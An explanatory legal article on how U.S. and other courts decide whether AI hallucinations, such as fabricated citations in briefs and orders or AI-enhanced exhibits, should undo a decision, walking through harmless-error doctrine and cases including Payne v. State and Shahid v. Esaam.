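# When AI Errors Should Undo a Court's Decision

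## How courts undo results, and where AI errors enter a case

Lawyers, judges and people who represent themselves now use generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, to research the law, draft court papers and prepare evidence. Some of its output looks real but is false, such as a decision no court issued, a quotation no judge wrote or a recording of words nobody spoke. Lawyers call such output a hallucination. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

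The fine settled what the lawyers owed. Courts decide separately whether an error of this kind should ever cancel a decision, using rules they made for perjured witnesses, misread statutes and forged documents long before chatbots existed.

### Reversing, vacating and starting again

In the United States, the losing party in a trial court can usually appeal to a higher court. If the higher court finds no error, or only a harmless one that did not affect the result, it *affirms* and the result stands. If the lower court got the answer wrong, the higher court can *reverse*, so the party who lost now wins on that point. If the ruling is defective but the right answer is still open, it can *vacate*, which cancels the ruling without deciding who should have won. A *remand*, which sends the case back to the lower court for more work, usually comes with vacating and often with reversing. A *new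 trial* is the most expensive remedy because the verdict is thrown out and the parties must call their witnesses again. Trial judges can also order a new trial, and in a federal civil case the losing party has 28 days from the judgment to ask for one.

Vacating is the natural response when a ruling cites law that does not exist, because real law might still support the same outcome. On 22 October 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi vacated a preliminary injunction, which had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. The trial judge's orders had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case, and the appeals court sent the lawsuit to a different judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). In May 2026, the Supreme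 Court of Georgia likewise vacated a trial court's order and remanded in *Payne v. State*, and neither decision ended the underlying case.

### Appeals and later motions

On appeal, a higher court looks for errors in the record of what happened in the lower court. In most federal civil cases the loser has 30 days from the judgment to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party. After that the judgment is final, and the loser has to ask the court that issued it to reopen the case. In federal civil cases, Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the grounds for reopening, which include mistake, newly discovered evidence, fraud or misconduct by the other side, a void judgment, and other reasons that justify relief. Requests based on mistake, new evidence or fraud must be made within one year at most. Convicted defendants have other late options, chiefly a motion for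 a new trial and a habeas corpus petition, in which a prisoner challenges the lawfulness of the detention.

The available route depends a good deal on the kind of AI error. Anyone with access to a legal database can find a fake citation in a ruling on the day the judge issues it, well before the deadline to appeal, but a convincing fake recording may go undetected until long after that deadline.

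### Why "void" is a narrow word

A void judgment has no legal force from the start, and very few judgments qualify, though people often say that one citing imaginary cases must be void. The leading case is *United Student Aid Funds v. Espinosa* (2010). Francisco Espinosa, who was bankrupt, proposed a repayment plan that would wipe out the interest on his student loans. The law allowed this only if a bankruptcy court found, in a separate proceeding, that repayment would cause "undue hardship". The court approved the plan without that finding. As Courthouse News recounts, the lender knew about the plan but neither objected nor appealed. Years later it asked the courts to treat the order as void under Rule 60(b)(4).

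The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to void the judgment, although the bankruptcy court had made a legal error. A judgment is void only in the "rare instance" of certain jurisdictional errors, where the court had no power over the dispute or the parties, or of a due process violation that deprives a party of "notice or the opportunity to be heard". Justice Clarence Thomas called this list "exceedingly short", since a longer one would let losing parties skip the appeal and attack the judgment whenever they liked.

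Under that test, a judgment that rests on an invented precedent is wrong but still binding, because the court had jurisdiction and the loser had notice and a chance to be heard. Such a judgment is *voidable*, meaning that it is valid until a court sets it aside. *Espinosa* makes it hard for losers to argue that they had no chance to be heard on a precedent that nobody can look up. The lender in that case was also denied a procedural right, to receive a formal summons, but the Court held that its actual knowledge of the plan was enough.

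Many federal appeals courts used to let parties challenge a void judgment at any time, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Coney Island Auto Parts v. Burton*, decided on 20 January 2026. An auto-parts company had argued that a judgment against it was void because the other side had never properly served it with the lawsuit. According to Fox Rothschild's *Supreme Court Puts a Clock on Attacking Void Judgments* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Court held that a party who says a judgment is void must still file the Rule 60(b) motion within a reasonable time, and that due process does not guarantee unlimited time. A National Law Review article concludes that nobody can safely ignore a federal judgment, even one from a court without jurisdiction.

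### Where the errors come in

False legal authority takes two main forms. *Fabricated authority* does not exist at all. *Misattributed authority* is a real case cited for a point it does not support. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors in real court filings more finely, adding case names that belong to a different reference, wrong page numbers and altered quotations. In one of their examples, a defense lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation suit cited a real state decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about what a plaintiff must prove, a subject the decision does not address.

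The second kind is much harder to spot. A free lookup tool will expose a case that does not exist, but catching a misstated case takes a careful read, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project (Hicks, 2026). Misstated cases are therefore more likely than nonexistent ones to pass from a lawyer's brief into a judge's opinion. They are also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker, about 42 percent, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

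Most errors enter through a **brief**, the written argument that a party files. They include invented facts as well as invented law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony. Opposing lawyers have every reason to check a brief and often do. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure case, the bank's lawyers noticed six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief, and by the end the borrower's papers contained 23. New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) reports that the appeals court affirmed every order under challenge. But some lawyers win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits", Damien Charlotin, the researcher who keeps the tracker, told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

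A **proposed order** is a draft ruling that one side's lawyer, usually the winner's, writes for the judge to sign. American judges with crowded dockets rely on them heavily. If the draft cites a fake case and the judge signs it, the fake case becomes part of the court's reasoning. Charlotin's entry for *Payne* lists both a prosecutor and the judge as sources of the false citations, as one would expect if the citations came from a proposed order.

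Judges, their law clerks and other decision-makers can also introduce AI errors in their own drafts. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In May India's Supreme Court took up an insolvency tribunal's order after a lawyer alleged that all but two of the judgments it cited could not be verified.

An **exhibit** may be a deepfake, which AI has fabricated to look genuine, or a real recording that AI has enhanced. New York's highest court raised concerns about deepfakes in a 2026 case about how to authenticate video evidence, which means showing that a video is what the party offering it says it is.

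Finally, AI errors can enter a case through a **juror's research**. Judges tell jurors to decide on the evidence presented in court, and a juror who asks a chatbot about the law or the defendant brings in information that neither side can respond to. Federal evidence rules generally bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations, but make an exception for outside information that reached them. A lawyer can therefore use juror testimony to show that a juror consulted a chatbot, but not to show how the answer affected the discussion.

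| Where the error enters | Who is best placed to catch it | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| A party's brief | The opposing lawyer or the court, before any ruling | Did the court rely on the false material, and would the result have differed without it? |
| A proposed order | The losing party, before or after the judge signs | Did the judge decide independently, and can the order stand on real law alone? |
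| A judge's own draft | The losing party, usually on appeal | Must that party prove harm, or is a ruling reasoned this way defective in itself? |
| An exhibit | The opposing party, sometimes with a forensic expert | Is the exhibit what its sponsor says it is, and if not, did it sway the verdict? |
| A juror's research | Another juror | Did outside information reach the jury, and could it have affected the verdict? |

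A ruling that exposes a fake case can also help spread it. Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his 2023 opinion with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial research databases, at first included the full text with live links to other fake cases. Within days, both replaced the text with an image. Only one other court has cited the fake since, and it did so as a warning.

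### How many cases

The most widely cited count is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. Demir put the total at 2,203 in October 2026, including 1,264 matters from that year. By 23 November it had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Matthew Lee, an English barrister who keeps a separate UK list, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

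Several writers have broken down Charlotin's data by who introduced the error. The 2026 update of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives worldwide figures. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) separates American cases by year. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted every American entry in October.

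| Count | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, to April 2026 (Cheong and colleagues) | 1,345 | 803 | 509 | 16 |
| US, 2025 (Langham) | 524 | 308 | 208 | 4 |
| US, 2026 to 27 July (Langham) | 668 | 405 | 256 | 4 |
| US, all years to 10 October 2026 (Vaquill AI) | 1,492 | 885 | 587 | not given |

People without lawyers account for about six entries in ten, lawyers for nearly all the rest, and judges for about one in a hundred.

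The flow of new cases may have peaked. Robert gives quarterly totals for 2026 of 462, 435 and 376, with 117 in less than eight weeks of the fourth quarter, a pace that would bring that quarter to about 200. Charlotin credits better AI tools. Liu and colleagues were less optimistic in June, after asking eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents. They found that the share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25 percent in the oldest models to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. The newest model they tested dates from late 2025, so the later court figures are a better guide to the present. But those figures may make the trend look better than it is, because decisions can take time to reach the tracker and misattributed cases are easier to miss than invented ones.

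These numbers are tiny relative to the volume of litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023, or one in 42,000. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

That ratio reflects only detected cases, however. As the UNC Law Library post points out, the public record contains only the instances in which someone was caught and a court reported it. Counts of the known cases also differ: in early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, Lexis 889 and Westlaw 797. State courts handle the vast majority of American litigation, including most criminal and family cases, but only about 340 of Charlotin's cases came from state courts, while about 720 were federal, because federal filings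 are easier to search.

Cases usually enter the tracker because a judge noticed false material in a party's papers and wrote about it, so the judge knew it was false before relying on it. This also explains why so few of them raise the question of undoing a result. Of the fifty most recent decisions in Charlotin's list as of early May 2026, half ended in a warning or an order to explain the citations. Others ended in fines or struck briefs. Only two, *Payne* and the Québec arbitration, canceled a decision already made.

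AI errors that get into a ruling are probably the most undercounted. A lawyer who finds a fake citation in an opponent's brief benefits from pointing it out immediately, but a fake citation in a ruling comes to light only if the losing party checks the judge's citations and can still afford to appeal. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers, the largest group on the tracker, lack access to the commercial databases that make checking easy.

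## What makes an error harmless

A party who finds an AI error in time to appeal can still lose, because courts do not undo a result over a mistake that made no difference. Three federal provisions require this. Under section 2111 of title 28 of the United States Code, appeals courts must disregard any error that does not affect the parties' "substantial rights". Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure applies the same requirement to criminal cases in nearly the same words. Rule 61 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure extends it to civil cases and covers mistakes by the parties as well as by the judge, so it applies to both a lawyer's AI-altered exhibit and a judge's misreading of a statute. Every state has a similar rule.

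These rules arose because appeals courts in England and America reversed judgments over trivial errors in the nineteenth century. According to Wetmore's *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (2026), English judges largely kept doing so after Parliament tried to stop them in 1873 and again in 1907. American defense lawyers learned to exploit the habit, and the U.S. Supreme Court later described the criminal trial of that era as "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". Congress passed the first federal harmless-error statute in 1919.

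### The two main tests

The Supreme Court gave the vague phrase "substantial rights" a working meaning in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Simon Brown, a broker, had used false applications to help several customers get federally insured loans. Prosecutors charged 32 people with one big conspiracy, but their evidence showed at least eight small ones, connected only through Brown. The government argued that the mismatch did no harm because it had enough evidence to convict each defendant in a separate trial.

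The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that appeals judges must ask how the error affected the actual jury, and that it is not enough for the remaining evidence to support the verdict. Judges uphold the conviction if they are sure that the error had little or no influence on the jurors. They overturn it if they cannot say "with fair assurance" that the error did not substantially sway the judgment, or if they still have "grave doubt" about whether it did.

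The law is less settled on which side must persuade the court. Rutledge declined to set a general presumption and thought it should depend on whether the error was merely technical or naturally tended to hurt a party. On direct appeal from a criminal conviction, the prosecution must show that the error was harmless, as Edwards explains in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors* (2024), and a judge in grave doubt should rule for the defendant. Edwards adds that many appeals courts seem to put the burden on the defendant anyway. These courts also disagree about how sure they must be that an error was harmless. Some require "fair assurance", while others require only a preponderance, meaning more likely than not. In civil cases, the party attacking the judgment normally has to show harm, so a company that lost a contract suit over an AI-altered invoice has a harder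 task on appeal than a convicted defendant does.

*Kotteakos* governs breaches of ordinary law, such as the rules of evidence. When an error violates the Constitution, courts apply the stricter test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chapman v. California* (1967). Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale were tried for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender, and neither testified. The prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that their silence pointed to guilt. California allowed this argument at the time, but the Supreme Court soon afterwards held it unconstitutional.

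In Chapman v. California, the Court held that a constitutional error does not always require reversing a conviction, but that the state, as the side that benefited, must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The Court saw little difference between this test and asking whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that the error had contributed. The evidence against Chapman and Teale was reasonably strong, but the Court reversed their convictions because fair-minded jurors might have acquitted them if they had not heard the prosecutor comment on their silence. A few errors, such as trial before a biased judge, are called structural and always require reversal.

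Errors are easier to excuse once a defendant's appeals have failed. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), a Wisconsin prisoner who said he had shot his brother-in-law by accident sought habeas corpus from a federal court. The prosecutor had told the jury that the prisoner never mentioned an accident before trial, though he had a right to stay silent after a court read him his rights. By five votes to four, the justices held that federal judges reviewing state convictions on habeas should use the *Kotteakos* test even for constitutional errors, and that the prisoner must show "actual prejudice". They cited the states' interest in final judgments and the difficulty of retrying a case years later, when witnesses have scattered and memories have faded.

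Under *O'Neal v. McAninch* (1995), a habeas judge who is in grave doubt about an error's effect should rule for the prisoner. But under a 1996 statute, if a state court has found a constitutional error harmless, a federal judge can grant relief only if that finding was unreasonable. *Brecht* also left open the possibility that a deliberate and especially egregious error might justify relief even if it did not substantially influence the verdict. A prosecutor knowingly showing the jury a deepfake would probably be such an error.

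*Brecht* also illustrates how little these tests constrain the judges who apply them. The improper remarks took up less than two pages of a 900-page transcript. Wisconsin's appeals court found them harmful, but its supreme court found them harmless. A federal trial judge then found them harmful, a federal appeals court found them harmless, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the federal appeals court. The state supreme court and the federal trial judge reached opposite conclusions even though both applied the *Chapman* test.

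### Did the error sway the decision, or was the result right anyway?

"Harmless" can mean two things. On the influence reading, an error is harmless if it did not sway the people who made the decision. On the right-anyway reading, it is harmless if they would have reached the same result without it. The two are easy to confuse because an error that changed a verdict must also have influenced the jury. But an error can weigh heavily with jurors who would have convicted without it, and that error is harmless only on the right-anyway reading.

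The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) states the influence reading most clearly. The trial judge had given the jury in a murder case a defective definition of reasonable doubt. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a reviewing court should ask whether the verdict this jury gave was "surely unattributable to the error", not whether a jury would surely have convicted without the error. His reason was that the Sixth Amendment guarantees a verdict by a jury. A trial judge may not order a jury to convict, however strong the evidence, and appeals judges come close to doing so when they uphold a conviction because a hypothetical jury would have convicted. Sullivan's jury had never found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, properly defined, so there was no valid verdict to examine and the conviction had to be reversed automatically.

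Six years later, in *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Court moved toward the right-anyway reading. Ellis Neder, a Florida lawyer and property developer, had left more than $5 million off his tax returns. The trial judge wrongly kept the jury from deciding whether this omission was "material", meaning capable of influencing the tax authorities. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether it was clear beyond a reasonable doubt that a rational jury would have convicted without the error. The Court found that it was, since Neder had never disputed that $5 million was material. A retrial would have gone over other issues, which the jury had already decided under proper instructions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist added that a court should not call the error harmless if the defendant contested the missing point and offered evidence that could support the opposite finding. Scalia and two other justices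 dissented from the harmless-error ruling.

The Court has not chosen between the two tests. In 2012 it heard *Vasquez v. United States*, which raised the question directly, but several justices doubted that the tests differed in practice, and the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. Figures that Edwards takes from Jason Solomon's 2005 study of 263 published federal appeals opinions suggest that they differ a great deal. Courts that asked whether the outcome would have been the same found the error harmless 93 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for courts that asked how the error affected the trial. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of the tests, because a judge who already thinks the defendant guilty may pick the test that makes it easy to affirm. The comparison also rests on a small number of analyses, since fewer than one in five used any test.

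The two readings disagree more sharply about AI errors than about most other mistakes. Suppose a judge dismisses a tenant's claim based solely on a precedent that a chatbot invented, but a real decision that nobody cited leads to the same outcome. On the influence reading, this error is about as harmful as possible, because the judge's opinion gives the fake case as the reason. On the right-anyway reading, it is harmless, because the tenant loses under real law too.

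Because juries give no reasons, appeals judges can often conclude that a jury paid little attention to a mistake. A written ruling makes that harder. The judge who wrote it also can't help by testifying later that the fake case did not matter. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), which concerned harm from a defense lawyer's mistakes, the Supreme Court said courts should not consider evidence of how the decision-maker actually reached the decision unless it is already in the record.

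Scalia's objection to the right-anyway reading is weaker in the tenant's case, though, because he was protecting the role of the jury, and no jury decided the tenant's point of law. Appeals courts routinely decide questions of law afresh, but they are in a much worse position to judge what jurors would have decided without the deepfake at the center of the case. The right-anyway reading is therefore stronger when the AI error is a false citation than when it is a false exhibit.

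### An AI-enhanced video and an 85 percent chance

In a hypothetical trial for robbing a shop, the security camera recorded the robber's face as a blur, and the prosecution shows the jury a version sharpened by AI software. The trial judge admits it over the defense's objection, and the jury convicts. The appeal judges agree that the jury should not have seen the sharpened video, because nobody could show that the added detail came from the camera rather than the software. But the other evidence is good. A shop assistant identified the defendant, and a witness saw his car outside. The appeal judges think there is an 85 percent chance that the jury would have convicted without the sharpened video, which leaves a 15 percent chance that it changed the outcome.

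If the trial judge broke only a rule of evidence, *Kotteakos* applies. A court that favors the right-anyway reading would probably affirm, since 85 percent is far above "more likely than not" and many judges would call it fair assurance. But Rutledge asked whether the error had a substantial influence, and the 85 percent figure does not measure that. If the prosecutor built the closing argument around the sharpened face, and the jurors asked to see it again while they deliberated, the judges could believe both that a conviction was 85 percent likely anyway and that the video almost certainly helped to produce this one. The court should then reverse. If the original footage already showed the robber's limp and distinctive jacket, and the software only made them a little clearer, the influence was slight and the court should affirm on either reading.

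The error would be constitutional if, for example, the judge had also refused to let the defense question the technician who made the enhancement, violating the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Chapman*, the state would then have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error was harmless, and a 15 percent chance that the video decided the case is a reasonable possibility in the ordinary sense. The conviction would also fail under *Neder*, which requires that the same verdict be clear beyond a reasonable doubt, because this defendant, unlike Neder, contested the point at issue.

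Now suppose the state courts wrongly affirm despite the constitutional error, and the man seeks habeas corpus in federal court. Under *Brecht*, that court would again apply the *Kotteakos* test, but this time the man would bear the burden, and he would probably lose.

| Route | Who must persuade the court | Test | Likely result at 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal, breach of an evidence rule (*Kotteakos*) | Prosecution | Fair assurance that the error did not substantially sway the verdict | Conviction stands, unless the video clearly weighed with the jury |
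| Direct appeal, constitutional error (*Chapman*) | Prosecution | No reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict | New trial |
| Federal habeas, constitutional error in a state trial (*Brecht*) | Prisoner | Substantial and injurious effect on the verdict | Conviction stands |

Courts attach no official numbers to these phrases, and the 85 percent is only a way to compare them. The Supreme Court came closest to giving a range in *Strickland*. A defendant who complains of a lawyer's mistakes must show more than some conceivable effect on the result, but need not show that a different result was more likely than not. Edwards translates this into a threshold between zero and 50 percentage points.

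Edwards would rather measure the effect of an error than guess at it, and this approach suits enhanced video well. Researchers could show the original footage to one group of mock jurors and the enhanced version to another, then compare how often each group convicts. But the results would describe jurors in general, and under *Sullivan* what matters is the verdict of the particular jury that heard the case.

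English judges would ask a different question about the video. Under the Criminal Appeal Act 1968, as Parliament amended it in 1995, the Court of Appeal must allow an appeal if it thinks the conviction is "unsafe" and must dismiss it otherwise. There is no separate test for constitutional errors, and neither side has to prove that a particular mistake was harmful or harmless. The judges look at the conviction as a whole and decide whether they can rely on it. Like the right-anyway reading, this test depends on the judges' own confidence in the result. But in *R v Pendleton* (2001), a case about new evidence, the House of Lords advised judges to check their view by asking whether the evidence might reasonably have affected the jury's decision to convict. Judges who put the chance of an acquittal at 15 percent would then find it hard to call the robbery conviction safe.

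### The argument over the doctrine

The economists' defense of harmless error weighs the burdens of a retrial against the chance that it will change the result. William Landes and Richard Posner, who analyzed the doctrine economically in 2001, called it "probably the most cited rule in modern criminal appeals". A new trial is expensive, and it may let a guilty defendant go free because the evidence has gone stale. If the result is almost certain to be the same, a retrial does the public little good. Suppose courts retried a hundred cases like the robbery, and each new jury did what the old one would have done without the video. About 15 results would change, or roughly one in seven. If the judges were 99 percent sure of the outcome, it would take about a hundred retrials to change one result. A wrong conviction is worse than a wrong award of money, so this reasoning also supports Rutledge's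 view that courts should not judge harm in criminal cases as they do in civil ones.

The harmless-error test leaves out the value of preventing future errors. Courts that call an error harmless often do not decide whether it was an error, and the American Judges Association's *Should We Rethink Harmless Error* (2020) argues that trial judges and prosecutors then never learn what the law requires. The article proposes that appeals courts also consider whether a reversal would help prevent future errors and whether the error substantially harmed an interest that the law protects. With new kinds of evidence such as AI-enhanced video, if appeals courts always found any error harmless without deciding whether there was one, trial judges would have no appellate guidance on when to admit it.

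Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a court is free to rule that the video was inadmissible and still affirm, although it doesn't have to. Edwards, responding to a similar proposal by the law professor Justin Murray, also objects that nobody has said how to measure harm to these wider interests, or how much harm should be enough to undo a conviction.

On the usual view, a harmless constitutional error still violates the defendant's rights, and the court merely withholds the remedy. Daniel Epps argues in *Harmless Errors and Substantial Rights* (2018) that harmlessness is part of the definition of the right, so an error is harmless only if the state did not obtain the conviction by violating the defendant's rights. This would explain why the Supreme Court can impose *Chapman* on state courts, and Epps thinks judges would find it harder to weaken constitutional rights without admitting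 it. Greabe defends the usual view in *Criminal Procedure Rights and Harmless Error* (2018), partly out of concern about how the redefinition would affect other areas of law.

The robbery trial shows a possible drawback of Epps's approach. If the right to question the technician exists only when denying it does harm, a judge who denies it when the evidence is overwhelming has not violated the Constitution. On the usual view, the judge has violated it, and an appeals court can say so even if it lets the conviction stand.

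The most troubling evidence against the doctrine comes from people whom DNA testing later proved innocent. In Brandon Garrett's study of 200 of them, which Wetmore draws on, courts had ruled an error harmless in 32 percent of the cases with written decisions. In 16 percent, the court accepted that a claim had merit but denied relief because the error was harmless. Those made up about a third of the sixty cases where a court found merit. One of the 200, Ron Williamson, spent eleven years on death row in Oklahoma. The state's highest criminal court found errors in his trial, above all in its reliance on forensic methods that experts later judged unreliable, but held them harmless in light of the other evidence. That evidence included Williamson's account of a dream, which prosecutors had presented as a confession. In 1999 DNA testing cleared him and identified one of the prosecution's key witnesses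 as the murderer.

Wetmore's explanation is that judges treat the remaining evidence as though the error had not affected it. A mistaken identification early in an investigation can shape later identifications and even confessions, and in experiments, hearing about a confession has influenced witnesses' identifications of a culprit. The judges' 85 percent estimate could be wrong for the same reason. If the police showed the sharpened face to the shop assistant before the assistant picked out the defendant, the identification is partly a product of the software, and judges who set aside only the video would still be counting evidence that the error had influenced.

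Garrett's figures do not measure how often harmless-error rulings are wrong, because he studied only people who turned out to be innocent. They leave out all the guilty defendants whose convictions courts rightly upheld. Wetmore accepts that the doctrine avoids expensive retrials of people who are probably guilty, and warns that if it becomes harder to call an error harmless, judges may become less willing to find errors at all.

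Wetmore therefore suggests some compromises. An appeals court could send a case back for a hearing on how much the error mattered, where the defense could challenge the reliability of the remaining evidence. Trial courts could also ask jurors to rate the importance of each disputed piece of evidence on a form after the verdict. In the robbery case, these ratings would be better than the appeals judges' own guess about the video, although people are often unaware of what influenced them, and jurors may not admit to relying on something they should have ignored.

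## When a ruling relies on cases that do not exist

A lawyer is at fault for citing an invented case in a brief, but the court errs only if a judge relies on that case in a ruling, and most invented cases never get that far. When the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, imposed a $2,500 sanction over AI-fabricated citations in one appeal, it was punishing the lawyer's conduct, not correcting a ruling. If a judge spots the fake and decides on real law, there is no error to correct on appeal. The appeal must also usually come from the side the fake case hurt, because American courts do not let parties benefit from errors they invited.

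A judge may cite an invented case alongside four real ones for a rule that nobody disputes, and deleting it would change nothing. In other rulings, the invented case may be the only support. A judge can also rely on invented cases in a brief and then grant the motion in one line that cites none of them. Appeals courts presume that a ruling is correct until the losing party shows otherwise from the record, and that party may suspect the judge relied on the invented cases but can't prove it. A ruling with written reasons is therefore easier to overturn than one without them.

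### Orders that the winning lawyer drafted

When a judge signs a proposed order, the law treats its text as the judge's own. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a sex discrimination suit in which the trial judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings. The justices criticized judges who adopt such drafts wholesale, but held that the findings were still the court's and deserved the usual deference. A fake case in a signed order is therefore the court's error, even if someone else drafted the order.

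In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals faced this problem in *Shahid v. Esaam*. Nimat Shahid had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce from Sufyan Esaam and set the decree aside. She argued that the court should not have allowed service by publication, which means notifying someone of a lawsuit through a newspaper when a diligent search has failed to find them. The trial judge denied her petition in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in her response to the petition, and she purportedly prepared the order.

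On appeal, Shahid pointed out the two fake cases and argued that they made the order "void on its face". Lynch's brief ignored the argument. Of its 15 citations, 11 were invented or irrelevant, and one of the invented citations supported a request that Shahid pay Esaam's legal fees for the appeal. The appeals court vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing on Shahid's petition, and fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The judges made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a law blog post that quotes the opinion at length, describes the decision as the first its author had seen in which a court noted such a citation in a judge's ruling.

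Shahid's complaint about the newspaper notice has much more legal weight than her complaint about the fake citations. If the notice was improper, the divorce court may never have had power over her, which is one of the few defects that can make a judgment void. Two fake citations in a later order are not such a defect, but Shahid had appealed that order directly, so the appeals court could cancel it as an ordinary error without deciding whether it was void. The divorce itself stood while the trial court reconsidered.

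*Payne v. State* involved a murder conviction and far more false citations. After a traffic accident, Hannah Payne blocked in Kenneth Herring with her car, then killed him. According to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*, she testified that she was trying to stop him from leaving the scene, and her lawyers argued self-defense. The jury convicted her of murder and false imprisonment, and she is serving life plus 13 years. She asked the trial court for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request in a brief and prepared most of the order denying it, which the court issued on 12 September 2025.

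The justices of the Supreme Court of Georgia raised the false citations themselves, at an oral argument that had begun with whether Payne's trial lawyer had been ineffective. When they asked Leslie about the citations in the order, she said she did not believe they had been in the version she submitted, and that someone had revised it. The court ordered an explanation. A week later, Leslie acknowledged that she had used AI software to draft the briefs and the proposed order, and had not checked the cases it produced.

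By a rough count from the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, at least eleven bad citations reached the signed ruling. The justices had listed nine citations in the order that were invented or did not support the point they were cited for. Leslie added twelve more from her trial court briefs, at least one of which was also in the order, and the justices found another in both the briefs and the order. Leslie also withdrew nine authorities from the brief she had filed in the Supreme Court of Georgia.

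On 5 May 2026 the court vacated the order without dissent and told the trial court to write a new one, free of fictitious or misattributed cases and not drafted by either side's lawyers. It suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required 12 extra hours of legal training before she could return. It also admonished the Clayton County District Attorney's office. Justices LaGrua and Colvin dissented only from that admonishment, because they thought it was enough that the district attorney had apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally, because Leslie had filed the papers on the office's behalf.

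The justices canceled the order because it contained "numerous fictitious or misattributed case citations". They did not ask whether Payne would have lost her motion anyway, as a harmless-error test would require. They said they were concerned about the integrity of the proceedings and relied on their inherent authority to control them. That makes *Payne* the best American authority for the view that a ruling that relies on false law is defective in itself, at least when an appeals court can replace it with little effort.

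Payne won only a new order, and she remains convicted. That remedy fits the defect, because the false citations entered the case in papers that lawyers filed after the verdict in her December 2023 trial, so they could not have influenced the jury. But the trial court can deny the motion again with real citations, and a judge who has already reached a conclusion may look mainly for cases that support it. The ban on using lawyers' drafts at least forces the court to write its own order. The justices put off the merits of her appeal, so Payne has to wait because of the prosecutor's mistake.

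### Errors from the judge's own chambers

The false material in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* did not come from a lawyer. Teachers, students, parents and organizations sued in June 2025 to stop Mississippi from enforcing House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity programs. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that a judge can grant before the case is fully argued and that normally lasts about two weeks.

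Much of that order did not match the lawsuit before him. It listed eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties, among them the Mississippi Library Association and a student group at Jackson State University, and two state officials whom nobody had sued. It quoted the statute as containing phrases, such as "critical race theory", that are not in it. As Robinson recounts, it also stated, with no evidence in the record, that the law had already led three colleges or universities to cancel programs, and it relied on declarations from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

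The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate took the order off the public docket, replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and refused to restore the first one. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he justified this by saying that Rule 60(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to fix clerical mistakes and oversights, and that neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the restraining order.

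Rule 60(a) is a poor fit for what happened. It is meant for slips such as a wrong date, a mistyped sum or a misspelled plaintiff's name, where the document doesn't match what the judge decided. Testimony from people who may not exist is part of the reason for the decision, so replacing it means giving new reasons for the same result. Removing the original also made the errors harder to appeal, because an appeals court works from the record. The Fifth Circuit judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later filing.

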